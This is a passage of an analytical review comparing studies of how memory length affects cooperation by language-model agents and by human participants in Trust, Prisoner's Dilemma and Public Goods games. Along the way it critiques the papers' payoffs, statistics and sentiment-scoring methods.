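Under the printed rules, a trustee always gains in the current round by defecting, while an investor gains by defecting only if the trustee is more likely than not to keep the returns. Tewolde and colleagues note that working out what rational players would do in a single round takes two steps, because investing becomes a mistake only once the investor expects the trustee to defect.

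An investor that also considered later rounds would have another reason to invest, so its expectations would have to be even lower for defection to make sense. Defection is therefore evidence of pessimism in an investor but not in a trustee.

Liu and colleagues don't state which role had the longer record. If it was the investor, its partner shared only 22% to 41% of the time, depending on the model, so the investor's pessimism about the next move would have been accurate. If it was the trustee, its defections don't show what it expected.

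### Whether the Trust Game had two roles at all

The reported payoffs suggest the models didn't play by the printed rules. When players see no past rounds, their moves don't depend on each other, so their average payoff can be predicted from how often they cooperate. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in 5.3% of its choices in this condition. Under the printed rules, the two players average 10 points if the investor invests and 4 if it doesn't. Even if all of Qwen's cooperative moves were investments, the average would be only 4.64, but the reported average is 4.72.

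The predicted average for Qwen is exactly 4.72 if both players instead have the trustee's payoffs, which are 20 for defecting against a cooperator, 10 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 2 for cooperating alone. The same calculation comes within about 0.02 points of the reported average for all seven models. These payoffs also explain why some of the paper's averages are above 10, which the printed rules don't allow. When one player defects and the other cooperates, they earn 20 and 2, an average of 11.

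(The averages might instead cover trustees alone. But then investors and trustees would have to have cooperated almost equally often, despite their different incentives.)

In either case, the separate rates for investors and trustees worked out earlier from these averages are almost certainly wrong, and so is anything inferred from them about accurate pessimism or calculated gain. If both players had the trustee's payoffs, the "Trust Game" was another Prisoner's Dilemma. Liu and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the exact rules given to each player.

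If both players had the same payoffs, the gaps in the table would be a fair comparison of long and short memories, because the players wouldn't also differ in role. But a defection would no longer show that a player expected its partner to defect, and greed would explain some results as well as a grudge would. For example, the Llama-4-Scout player that could see 80 rounds defected almost constantly, while its partner kept cooperating about a third of the time. With the same payoffs, that player would have earned about 9 points a round, slightly more than the 8.4 that Scout's players averaged when both could see only two rounds. Its partner would have earned about 4.

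### One forgetful player in a group of three

The same experiment in the Public Goods Game doesn't have this problem, since all three players have the same payoffs. The table shows the group's cooperation rate, in percent, by how many players could see 80 rounds instead of 2.

| Model | None see 80 | One sees 80 | Two see 80 | All see 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
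| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 45.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that even one long-memory player spreads distrust through the group. The results for Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B fit that conclusion. In GPT-OSS-20B's groups with two long-memory players, those two contributed 5% of the time and the third player 38%.

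Llama-4-Scout did the opposite. Its groups cooperated more when one or two members had long memories, and cooperation collapsed only when all three had them. In groups where two players could see 80 rounds, those two contributed 89.8% of the time, almost as often as the third player, who had a short memory. When all three could see 80 rounds, they contributed 45.8% of the time.

So for Scout, seeing 80 rounds doesn't by itself lead to defection. A member who sees only two rounds may soon return to contributing after someone defects, which would keep a run of defections from filling the others' records. The long record would then help sustain cooperation. This would fit both an agent that judges its partners by their behaviour and one that copies.

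The figures are noisy, though. Scout's 45.8% has a standard deviation of 24 points. GPT-OSS-20B's groups of three long-memory players cooperated 21.2% of the time here, compared with 5.2% in the main experiment under the same conditions. The 21.2% has a standard deviation of 22 points.

### Erasing the record of a partner that always defects

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested whether models would cooperate again if they could no longer see their partner's defections. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each model played 20 rounds, numbered 0 to 19, against a program that always defects. The payoffs were 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

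In round 14, the researchers left the record unchanged, removed the partner's defections, or cut the record to the last 3 or 7 rounds. They also varied whether the models saw any history and whether they had to write reflections on the game. The next table compares average cooperation, in percent, before and after the change.

| Change in round 14 | Before | After | Change (points) | Compared with no change |
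|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.2 | 19.8 | −5.36 | |
| Defections removed | 26.9 | 21.9 | −5.06 | +0.30 |
| Last 3 rounds kept | 24.9 | 20.5 | −4.37 | +0.99 |
| Last 7 rounds kept | 25.5 | 18.4 | −7.04 | −1.68 |

Monoli and colleagues report that erasing the defections failed to restore cooperation and deepened its collapse. The control group doesn't support the second claim. Cooperation fell by 5.36 points with the full record and by 5.06 points with the defections erased. With 288 decisions in each group after round 14, chance could easily produce differences of 4 points, so none of the three changes had a detectable effect. Cooperation also fell most in the group that kept seven rounds, which erases less than keeping three.

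Half of the agents never saw any history, so for them the four conditions were identical. Their changes still ranged from −0.69 points in the control to −5.95 where the researchers removed defections from the history, and that range is a good measure of the noise.

Among the agents that saw their history, cooperation fell by 10.02 points in the control and by only 4.17 when the defections disappeared. This is the opposite of what Monoli and colleagues claim, though the difference is hardly larger than the noise. Much of the control group's decline also happened long before round 14. All the agents with memory cooperated in round 0, before their partner had done anything, and almost all defected in round 1. Round 0 counts towards the "before" average, and it accounts for more than 6 of the 10 points if the control agents started from about the same average as the other agents with memory.

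The erasure may not have been complete either. Agents that wrote reflections kept them in the prompt, and these could include statements that the partner had defected consistently. Monoli and colleagues argue that the models' own words anchored them to defection. Cooperation fell by 8.26 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.65 among those that didn't. But the difference was about 5 points even in the control, where no evidence had disappeared, so it doesn't show that reflections prevented a recovery. The researchers suggest erasing the reflections too in future work, which would test their argument directly.

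They also report that agents retaliated 92% of the time after a defection. However, the partner defected in every round, and the counts behind the figure match how often the agents themselves had just cooperated or defected. The figure therefore seems to measure how often agents that had just defected did so again. Pattern copying could produce such a figure, but so could combining data from models that often cooperate and models that almost never do. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 46% of the rounds before the change, and Gemini 3 Flash in 4%.

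### Why a good planner would also refuse

Even a larger experiment of this kind couldn't show that the models had become paranoid or stopped planning, because defecting is the best response to a partner that always defects. Each cooperative move earns 0 points instead of 1 and doesn't change what the partner does later. Gemini 3 Flash never cooperated after round 14, so it got the best possible score in those rounds. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 38% of them and lost a point each time.

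An agent can't be certain that its partner will never respond. An offer in round 14 loses the agent 1 point, but if it works, it can bring 2 extra points in each of the five remaining rounds, so it is worth making if its chance of success is above 10%. An agent that makes no offer may think the chance is lower, such as 5%, or may consider only the current round. The program ignores every offer, so even an extremely pessimistic forecast turns out to be correct.

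The experiment would be far more informative if the partner played tit for tat, because refusing to make an offer would then be a mistake that lowers the agent's results.

The agents without memory cooperated 25% to 42% of the time throughout, including in round 0, when all the agents with memory cooperated. Neither group had any history at that point, so something else in their prompts must have differed. The effect of memory in this study therefore doesn't come only from what the agents had seen.

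### Students who could see up to four rounds

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 368 university students in 46 groups of eight played 150 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round with a random, anonymous partner from their group. The payoffs were those of the memory experiments divided by 100. Before choosing, each student saw what the two of them had done in their last L meetings, with L between 0 and 4 depending on the group. Because partners were anonymous, students couldn't add to this record from memory.

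Cooperation started at about 50% in all the groups. It fell to about 10% when players saw no history. When they saw one to four past meetings, it dipped and then recovered to more than 50%. Over the last 70 rounds, cooperation was highest when players saw two meetings, at about 60%, significantly more than when they saw none or four.

Liu and colleagues cite this as evidence that people with too much memory become overwhelmed by noise and hold grudges. But a list of four meetings is unlikely to overwhelm anybody, and the students with four in view still cooperated far more than those with none. Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects, which they combine in a formula for how likely one conditional cooperator is to cooperate with another:

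probability of cooperating = (n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

Here n is the number of visible meetings in which the partner cooperated. The researchers fitted the other two values to the observed cooperation rates, which gave α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30.

The first factor represents the lasting effect of defections. If the partner cooperated in half of the visible meetings, this factor falls from 0.87 with two meetings visible to 0.76 with four. The second factor represents the stability of mutual cooperation. A student whose partner has always cooperated may still defect for a quick gain, but the chance of this falls from 30% with one meeting visible to 9% with two and under 1% with four. The formula reproduces the peak at two visible meetings, but a good fit isn't surprising because the formula has two adjustable values and only a few averages to match.

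The students' behaviour is more direct evidence. When the visible record contained only defections, students who saw one meeting were significantly more likely to try cooperating again than those who saw two, three or four. Language models with long records similarly stop making peace offers, but the students' caution needn't be paranoia, because four defections out of four are better evidence of an uncooperative partner than one out of one. A student who began with no idea how cooperative the partner was should expect cooperation 33% of the time after one defection and 17% after four.

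The first factor in the formula is closer to paranoia. If a partner cooperated half the time, the same student should expect cooperation half the time, however many meetings are visible. A student who cooperates less because more meetings are visible is giving defections extra weight. Anger could have the same effect without changing the student's expectations, which the results described here don't include.

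### When a longer record makes peace more expensive

Lengthening the record also changes how the partner is likely to respond. Ma and colleagues classed 70% to 80% of the students as conditional cooperators, who cooperate if their partner has done so in more than half of the visible meetings. After a run of defections, a player must cooperate once before such a partner cooperates if one meeting is visible, twice if two or three are, and three times if four are. With 80 rounds visible, the player would have to cooperate 41 times.

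In the Prisoner's Dilemma that the language models played, with a 99% chance of another round, a planner would have to give up 100 points in each of those 41 rounds before gaining anything. Given the chance that the game ends first, the attempt would be worthwhile only if the planner thought there was at least a 51% chance that the partner followed this rule. If one cooperative move were enough, a 1% chance would justify the attempt. A patient agent with reasonable beliefs could therefore try to restore cooperation after a short record of defections but refuse to after a long one.

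Language models may not follow such a rule, and the pairs with unequal memories should have avoided most of this loss. A partner that sees only two rounds can no longer see earlier defections after at most two cooperative moves, yet the long-memory players rarely cooperated. But the prompt told each player only how many rounds it could see itself, which gave the long-memory player no indication that it could restore cooperation so quickly. If Liu and colleagues added the partner's two-round limit to the prompt, a player that still planned ahead should offer to cooperate more often.

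## Growing pessimism in a population of Gemini agents

The clearest support for the suspicion account comes from a study with many more players and much shorter records. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had 100 agents, all run by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, play the Prisoner's Dilemma while moving around a two-dimensional space. As the agents' memory grew from no past encounters to three, cooperation fell from 90% to 8%, and their explanations sounded more and more negative.

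### One move for every neighbour

The study adapts the Social Particle Swarm, an older simulation in which players follow fixed rules. Hishiki and colleagues replaced the rules with Gemini. The plane is a square 500 units wide with its opposite edges joined, and each agent plays with everyone within 50 units. A run starts with random positions and random moves, half of them defections, and lasts 500 steps. In each step, an agent does the following:

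1. It reads its own position, current move, total score and personality scores, along with each neighbour's distance, direction and current move.
2. It decides how far to travel, up to 20 units, and in which direction.
3. It chooses to cooperate or defect.
4. It explains the decision in one or two sentences.

An agent gets 2 points for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating with a defector. Each payoff is divided by one plus the distance between the two agents, so closer neighbours matter more. An agent plays the same move against all its neighbours, so it can't cooperate with one while punishing another. The simulation flips 3% of moves at random.

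Agents with a memory see their last one, two or three encounters with each neighbour, including both players' moves and the points they themselves earned. Agents without a memory still see what every neighbour is currently doing.

The personality scores run from 0 to 1 and cover the Big Five traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Hishiki and colleagues drew the scores at random around an average of 0.5. They ran ten simulations for each memory length.

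### From clusters to scattered defectors

| Past encounters visible per neighbour | Cooperation rate | Average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.48 |

Agents without a memory gathered into a large, stable cluster of cooperators. With one visible encounter, clusters formed, collapsed when defectors invaded, and formed again, so the 26% cooperation rate is an average of good and bad periods. With three visible encounters, the agents quickly scattered and kept defecting. Some of the remaining 8% cooperation is probably accidental, since the random flips would produce 3% even if every agent chose to defect.

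Agents placed at random on this plane would have about 3.1 neighbours each. The populations with two or three visible encounters had fewer, so their members must have avoided one another to some extent. But some of the movement had a different cause. Defectors tended to drift left, at about 180 degrees, and Hishiki and colleagues suggest that Gemini picks the middle of the range when nothing nearby gives it a reason to choose a direction.

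Cooperation fell by 82 percentage points, and the first remembered encounter accounts for 64 of them, although it adds little to what an agent already sees. Accumulated bad evidence can't explain a drop this early. But a small change in how each agent reacts could grow into a large drop in cooperation, because every extra defection enters the records of several neighbours.

In a version of the simulation without personality scores, longer memory still had an effect, but the agents broadly kept cooperating. This fits Li and Shirado's finding that the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, cooperated 96% of the time in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The model seems to cooperate by default, and in this simulation its cooperation collapsed only when the agents had both a memory and assigned personalities.

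### Scoring the tone of the explanations

To find out how the agents interpreted their memories, Hishiki and colleagues collected every sentence in the explanations that contained a word such as "past", "history", "previous" or "remember". They scored each sentence from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive) with a small language model trained to classify sentences from film reviews. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2* reports that the model is 91.3% accurate on that kind of text.

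In the paper's first version, the average score fell from about +0.85 with no memory to about −0.45 with three visible encounters. If most sentences scored near one extreme or the other, about 92% were positive with no memory and 28% with three encounters. The revised version reports the same trend, and the researchers conclude that Gemini interprets longer memories more negatively.

The tone could reflect the state of the population, since agents surrounded by defectors have more negative events to describe. Hishiki and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the first 30 steps, before the populations had settled. The score still fell, from about +0.4 to about −0.1. This is the study's best evidence that suspicion comes before the collapse, but the drop is less than half as large as over the whole run. The populations had probably also begun to diverge by step 30, because cooperative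 clusters formed quickly when agents had no memory, and agents dispersed quickly when they could see three past encounters. A cleaner test would give Gemini identical situations and vary only how many past encounters it sees.

Another weakness is that the classifier must label every sentence either positive or negative. Hugging Face warns that the classifier's output for a plain statement of where a film was shot can change radically with the country named. The classifier might therefore label "My neighbour defected in the previous step" as negative, although the sentence only reports a fact.

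A text can also become more negative by losing friendly words without gaining hostile ones, as Liu and colleagues found in their word counts. Liu's traces would probably have scored as more negative too, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Hishiki and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could run both kinds of analysis on the same explanations.

The researchers designed neither the prompt nor the scores to detect planning. The prompt asked agents to explain themselves in terms of their personality and past interactions, and the researchers scored only sentences with words about the past. A sentence such as "Cooperating now will build trust later" would not have counted. The agents also wrote their explanations after giving their moves, so an explanation can't have influenced the choice it explains. In future work, Hishiki and colleagues plan to have agents reason before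 they choose.

### Accurate pessimism and assigned anxiety

With three encounters visible, about 92% of all moves were defections. An agent that described its past encounters as bad was therefore right, and its negative tone may be accurate pessimism rather than paranoia. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't measure what agents expected from a cooperative move or how their neighbours responded to one.

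The simulation flips some moves at random, which could help test whether agents are too suspicious. Suppose an agent has 17.6 neighbours, the average without memory, and all of them intend to cooperate. At least one will still defect by accident in about 41% of steps. If the agent can see three encounters with each neighbour, its record will contain at least one accidental defection about 80% of the time. An agent that mistook these accidents for hostility and began defecting would be more suspicious than its neighbours' intentions warranted. If the researchers logged which moves the simulation flipped, they could test for this by comparing how agents reacted to accidental and deliberate defections.

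The personality scores may also have introduced the suspicion that the study detects. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a framework for evaluating language-model agents in social games, includes threat sensitivity, anxiety and distrust in its definition of neuroticism. In an example that Hishiki and colleagues use to illustrate their method, an agent with a neuroticism score of 0.8 writes, "Given my high neuroticism, I am anxious about being exploited." It then defects and moves away from a defector. The agent attributes its behaviour to fear, but it was prompted to be fearful.

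Such agents were rare, however: given how the researchers drew the scores, only about 3% of agents would reach 0.8. The scores came from the same distribution at every memory length, so neuroticism alone can't explain why the tone worsened as memory grew. It could contribute only if it made agents react more strongly to what they remembered.

The next table shows how strongly three traits correlated with behaviour when one encounter was visible. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

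| Trait and behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness and cooperation | 0.55 |
| Agreeableness and number of neighbours | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness and distance moved | −0.22 |
| Extraversion and distance moved | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism and cooperation | −0.23 |

Neurotic agents cooperated less, as the suspicion account predicts, but neuroticism explains only about 5% of the variation in cooperation between agents, while agreeableness explains about 30%. The agreeableness result doesn't settle the question of motive either, because an agreeable agent might cooperate out of kindness or trust.

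Even the link with neuroticism may reflect dislike of risk more than distrust. A person can think a partner will probably cooperate and still refuse to take the chance. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a human experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues in which less neurotic people cooperated more when real money was at stake, and their attitude to risk explained the difference.

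The agents' personalities might also have caused the collapse without making any of them fearful. Random scores produce some very disagreeable agents, whose defections give the others good reason to expect more. To test this, the researchers could give every agent 0.5 on every trait, which would keep personality in the prompt but remove the disagreeable minority. If the agents then kept cooperating even with a longer memory, the mix of personalities would be the more likely cause of the collapse.

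### Leaving instead of making peace

In a fixed pair, an agent can escape mutual defection only by persuading its partner to cooperate. The Gemini agents could leave their partners instead, and an isolated agent earns 0, which is better than the −1 for mutual defection.

That makes a peace offer less attractive even to an agent that plans well. As before, let q be the chance that an offer works and H the number of later steps the agent considers. Leaving distance aside, cooperating with a defector costs 1 point more than defecting back, and success improves every later step by 2 points. If the agent had to stay, the offer would pay when q × H was above 0.5. Compared with leaving, however, the offer costs 2 points and success gains only 1 point per step, so q × H must be above 2. An agent that looks 50 steps ahead should then make the offer only if it sees more than a 4% chance of success,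 instead of 1%. (This assumes that it can leave at once and would be alone afterwards. If it expects to find cooperators elsewhere, the threshold is higher still.)

A Gemini agent that abandons a bad neighbour may therefore be suspicious, short-sighted or sensible. But the freedom to leave doesn't always destroy cooperation. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), groups of eight agents played a public goods game for 16 rounds and could drop or add partners. The agents could see only their neighbours' previous moves. In single-model groups, Mistral and Llama 3 cooperated at least 86% of the time and tended to gain connections, while the less cooperative Gemma 3 lost them. These agents had no assigned personalities, and mutual defection carried no penalty.

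### Different records in pairs and populations

The next table compares the Gemini simulation with the Prisoner's Dilemma that Liu and colleagues used.

| | Liu and colleagues | Hishiki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The same one throughout | Several, who can come and go |
| Longest visible record | 80 rounds | 3 encounters per neighbour |
| What players see with no memory | None of the partner's moves | Each neighbour's current move |
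| Written reasoning | Before the move | After the move |
| Stated chance of another round | 99% | None mentioned |
| Moves flipped at random | None mentioned | 3% |

Gemini agents with no memory cooperated 90% of the time. They could see their neighbours' current moves and respond to them, so they are more comparable to Liu and colleagues' players who could see one past round than to those with no memory. All seven of Liu and colleagues' models cooperated at least 99% of the time when they could see one past round, though most cooperated in fewer than half of their moves when they had no memory.

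The two studies' results start to disagree when the records are slightly longer. With three visible rounds, Liu and colleagues' models still cooperated between 85% and 100% of the time, while Gemini's agents with three visible encounters cooperated only 8% of the time. This is most likely because the records differed. Five of Liu and colleagues' seven models had almost no defections in their records in this game. In the Gemini simulation, random starting moves and random flips produced defections regardless of what the agents intended, and an agent that punished one neighbour also hurt all the others.

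If that is right, the simulation can show how distrust spreads through a population, but it is poorly suited to determining why one player stops cooperating with one partner after eighty rounds. Its agents had no fixed partner whose cooperation they could try to regain, and the published description of the prompt does not mention how long the game would last.

### The omitted Gemma results and a retired model

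The first version of the paper also included agents that used Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, and they showed the opposite trend. With more memory, their cooperation rose from 28% to 56%, 63% and 77%, and their tone became less negative. Hishiki and colleagues argued then that a model's disposition determines whether memory helps or harms cooperation. The revised version omits the Gemma results "pending further validation", so they can't yet support that argument.

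The revision doesn't explain what needs validating, but the simulation's handling of unreadable answers could matter. When it can't read an agent's answer, it keeps the agent in place and records cooperation. This affected only about 0.006% of Gemini's decisions in the runs with personalities, but a small model might produce more unreadable answers as its prompt gets longer. Its measured cooperation would then rise with memory even if its choices didn't change.

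Without Gemma, the findings rest on one model, which is old by 2026 standards. Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available in February 2025 and shut it down on 1 June 2026, so researchers can no longer repeat the experiment through Google's service. They can still run the published code with a newer model, but a different result might be due to the change of model, so it wouldn't show that the original was wrong.

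## Changing how long the game lasts and asking players what they expect

Experimenters can test for suspicion and lost planning more directly by changing how long the game lasts or by asking players what they expect of their partners. Both methods are needed because the same chance of another round can justify cooperation for a trusting player and defection for a distrustful one, so a choice is hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows what the player expected.

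### How much trust cooperation requires

Suppose a player at the start of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma must choose between always defecting and playing grim trigger, and thinks the partner will also play one of these two strategies. Let d be the probability that the game continues after each round. Let the payoffs be T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector.

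If the partner plays grim trigger, a player who does the same gives up T − R in the first round and gains R − P in every later one. On average d/(1 − d) later rounds follow, so the total advantage over constant defection is

G = (R − P) × d/(1 − d) − (T − R)

If the partner always defects, the grim-trigger player loses P − S in the first round and then defects as well, so it loses nothing more. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice when the player's belief that the partner reciprocates is above

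p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + G)

Tit for tat has the same threshold, because it behaves like grim trigger against these partners. If G is zero or negative, cooperating never yields a higher payoff than defecting, even if the partner is certain to reciprocate. The table gives the threshold for payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0.

| Chance of another round (d) | Expected later rounds | G | Belief needed |
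|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 50 | 67% |
| 75% | 3 | 200 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 800 | 11% |
| 99% | 99 | 9,800 | 1% |

A player who thinks the partner has a 50% chance of reciprocating should defect when d is 60% and cooperate when it is 75%. A player who thinks the chance is only 20% should switch to cooperating when d is between 75% and 90%. If a player plans well, the value of d at which it switches therefore shows roughly how likely it thinks the partner is to reciprocate.

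When d is 50% or less, defection says nothing about trust, because even complete trust wouldn't make cooperation the better choice. When d is 99%, as Liu and colleagues told all their players, only extreme distrust can justify defection. That counts somewhat in favour of their explanation. But the threshold applies at the start of a game, and a grim-trigger partner that has already seen a defection will never cooperate again. After eighty bad rounds, the player has to judge whether its partner is the forgiving kind. (The earlier repair calculation gives the same percentages for these payoffs, since cooperating costs 100 points in the current round whatever the partner does.)

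### Practice makes people react to the future

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pools data from experiments in which people played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. The main dataset covers 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants, drawn from 15 papers. In most of these experiments, participants knew the chance of another round, played until the game ended at random, and then started again with a new partner.

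In older experiments, the continuation probability had only a weak effect on cooperation. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan raised it from 10.5% to 89.5%, and cooperation in the first round rose from 19% to 36%. Their participants played only one game at each setting, against a programmed partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the newer data to estimate how often people would have cooperated in the first round with the same payoffs but more practice. The table shows their estimates and the belief needed, calculated from the formula above.

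| Chance of another round | Belief needed | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | None is enough | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people cooperate at about the same rate whether the game will probably end at once or probably last. By their fifteenth, the two rates differ by 61 percentage points. Language models usually start each experimental game with no memory of earlier ones, so a model that ignores the chance of the game continuing in its first game is behaving much as inexperienced people do. The experimenter can't conclude from this that a record of defections has destroyed the model's ability to plan.

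People's weak reaction at the start probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the odds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length, and asked participants how many rounds they expected. When the correct answers were 2 and 4, their average guesses were 1.96 and 3.81. They cooperated more when the end was random than when they knew which round was last, even when the expected length was the same, as one would expect if they cared whether more rounds might follow.

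Some of what people learn with practice is about other people. A participant whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game with cooperation, although the new partner was probably somebody else. So a bad experience with one partner carries over to the next. People were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game that happened to last 15 rounds than after one that lasted 5, although the odds of another round hadn't changed.

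### Many people defect even when little trust is enough

The threshold predicts cooperation fairly well. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that by the seventh game, first-round cooperation averaged 56% in games where a 50% belief is enough to justify cooperation and 16% in games where it isn't.

In some of the experiments, participants wrote down a complete plan instead of only choosing round by round. The next table covers a game with a strong temptation to defect. If moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains a player 100 points, defecting against a cooperator gains an extra 257 and cooperating with a defector loses 186.

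| Chance of another round | Belief needed | Plan to always defect | Plan to play grim trigger or tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None is enough | 53% | 11% |
| 75% | 81% | 47% | 20% |
| 90% | 22% | 14% | 56% |
| 95% | 10% | 22% | 31% |

Constant defection becomes much less popular between 75% and 90%, which is also where the belief needed falls most. The last row doesn't continue the trend, but only 36 people played at 95%, and almost half of them chose plans other than the five most common.

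Even so, 14% to 22% of people planned to defect forever in games where cooperating was worth trying if they saw a 10% to 22% chance that the other player would cooperate too. We can't tell from their choices alone whether they were very distrustful or gave the future too little weight.

Raising the continuation probability can increase cooperation in two ways. A player who learns that the game will probably last longer has more to gain from cooperating, and can also reason that the partner has more to gain and is therefore more likely to cooperate. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that people's beliefs respond to how much cooperation pays. So if cooperation rises with the continuation probability, somebody must be taking the future into account, but part of the rise may come from greater trust. Experimenters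 have to measure beliefs to find out how much.

### Why contributions fell in Zurich

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) studied why contributions to a public good decline when people play repeatedly. Their experiment measured people's expectations separately from their willingness to contribute. The 140 participants, all students in Zurich, played in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group.

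To measure willingness to contribute, the researchers had each participant fill in a table stating how much they would contribute if the others contributed an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 tokens. The answers had consequences, because one randomly chosen member of each group had to contribute the amount given in their table. The table shows what a person would do at every level of cooperation by others, without requiring them to guess which level is likely.

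The same people also played ten ordinary rounds, with new groups each time. In every round they stated how much they expected the others to contribute, and they earned money for accurate forecasts. The researchers kept this payment small so that nobody would forecast low contributions just to offset their losses if the others contributed little.

Fischbacher and Gächter classed 55% of participants as conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% as free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. On average, however, people were willing to match others only partly. The average table was close to this rule:

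contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

Participants started by contributing about 8 tokens. If everyone followed the rule and expected others to repeat their last contributions, the average would fall to about 4.4 tokens in the next round, then 2.8, and eventually settle near 1.7. Contributions fall in this example without anyone becoming suspicious, because each person gives less than they expect from others and everyone then adjusts to the lower level.

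The way people formed their beliefs would not have caused contributions to decline by itself. Beliefs in the real experiment fell by about three-quarters of a token per round, but they fell because contributions were falling. The researchers tested this by simulating players who updated their beliefs as the participants had, but always contributed exactly what they expected from others. These players' contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When the simulated players instead used the participants' own tables, contributions declined.

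The participants were also slightly optimistic. In nearly every round of all six sessions, their average forecast was higher than the average contribution, so they were not overly suspicious of one another even as their forecasts fell.

The experiment adds a cause that neither side of the dispute about language models has considered much: unwillingness to match what others give. It reveals little about planning, because the researchers changed the groups every round to reduce the reasons for it. There is a hint of planning in the early rounds, when people contributed more than their tables predicted. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some may have been investing in future cooperation. Contributions followed the tables more closely in the second half, which would fit that explanation, since fewer rounds remained in which to benefit from cooperation.

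Researchers could run a similar experiment with language models by adding a few questions to the three-player Public Goods Game that Liu and colleagues used. They could ask a model whether it would contribute if neither, one or both of the other players did, and then how many it expects to contribute. They could ask this with 2 past rounds visible and again with 80. If the longer record changes only the forecasts, beliefs are the likely cause of the collapse. If it changes the stated contributions, the model has become less willing to cooperate with the same partners, and a version with no later rounds would help show whether planning is the reason.

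### One record, two expectations

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) measured beliefs in games where planning matters. One group of participants played Prisoner's Dilemmas of exactly eight rounds. Another played games with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, which also last eight rounds on average. In the rounds where the researchers asked about beliefs, participants estimated how likely their partner was to cooperate.

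After seven straight rounds of mutual cooperation, players in the fixed-length game put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round eight at below 60%, while players in the open-ended game put it at above 95%. Their partners' past behavior can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both games. The players in the fixed-length game had thought about what their partners would do with no future rounds left.

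Planning can therefore lower a player's expectations of cooperation, which makes suspicion harder to separate from planning than their definitions suggest. Researchers can also use this effect as a test. When the coming round is the last, a model that still plans ahead should lower its forecast, even after a perfect record of cooperation, while a model that only extends the pattern in the record should make the same forecast as it would if more rounds followed.

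The participants' beliefs were mostly accurate. People who cooperated in the first round while their partner defected lowered their estimate of the chance that the partner would cooperate next by more than 40 percentage points on average. Aoyagi and colleagues also found two small errors: people were too pessimistic at the start of the open-ended game and too optimistic near the end of the fixed-length one. The early pessimism is paranoia in the sense used here, but it appeared before any record of defections had built up.

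A player's forecast of the partner's next move doesn't show whether the player expects the partner to reciprocate. To help find this out, the researchers used the forecasts to infer what people believed about their partners' strategies. Suppose a player cooperates in round one and the partner defects. A partner who always defects will do so again, while one who plays tit for tat but opens with a defection will now cooperate. If the player considers only these two strategies and puts the chance of cooperation in round two at 30%, the player must believe there is a 30% chance that the partner is using the second. The full method combines forecasts from many rounds and considers more strategies. It assumes that people revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, which may not be true of everyone and is even less certain for a language model.

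In most of the groups that Aoyagi and colleagues identified, players chose the best strategy, or close to it, given their beliefs. Defectors and cooperators tended to expect different kinds of partners. Gill and Rosokha reached a similar conclusion by having participants choose from a list of ten strategies and state how common they thought each one was among the other participants. Beliefs strongly predicted cooperation, and most people chose strategies that would perform well if their beliefs were right.

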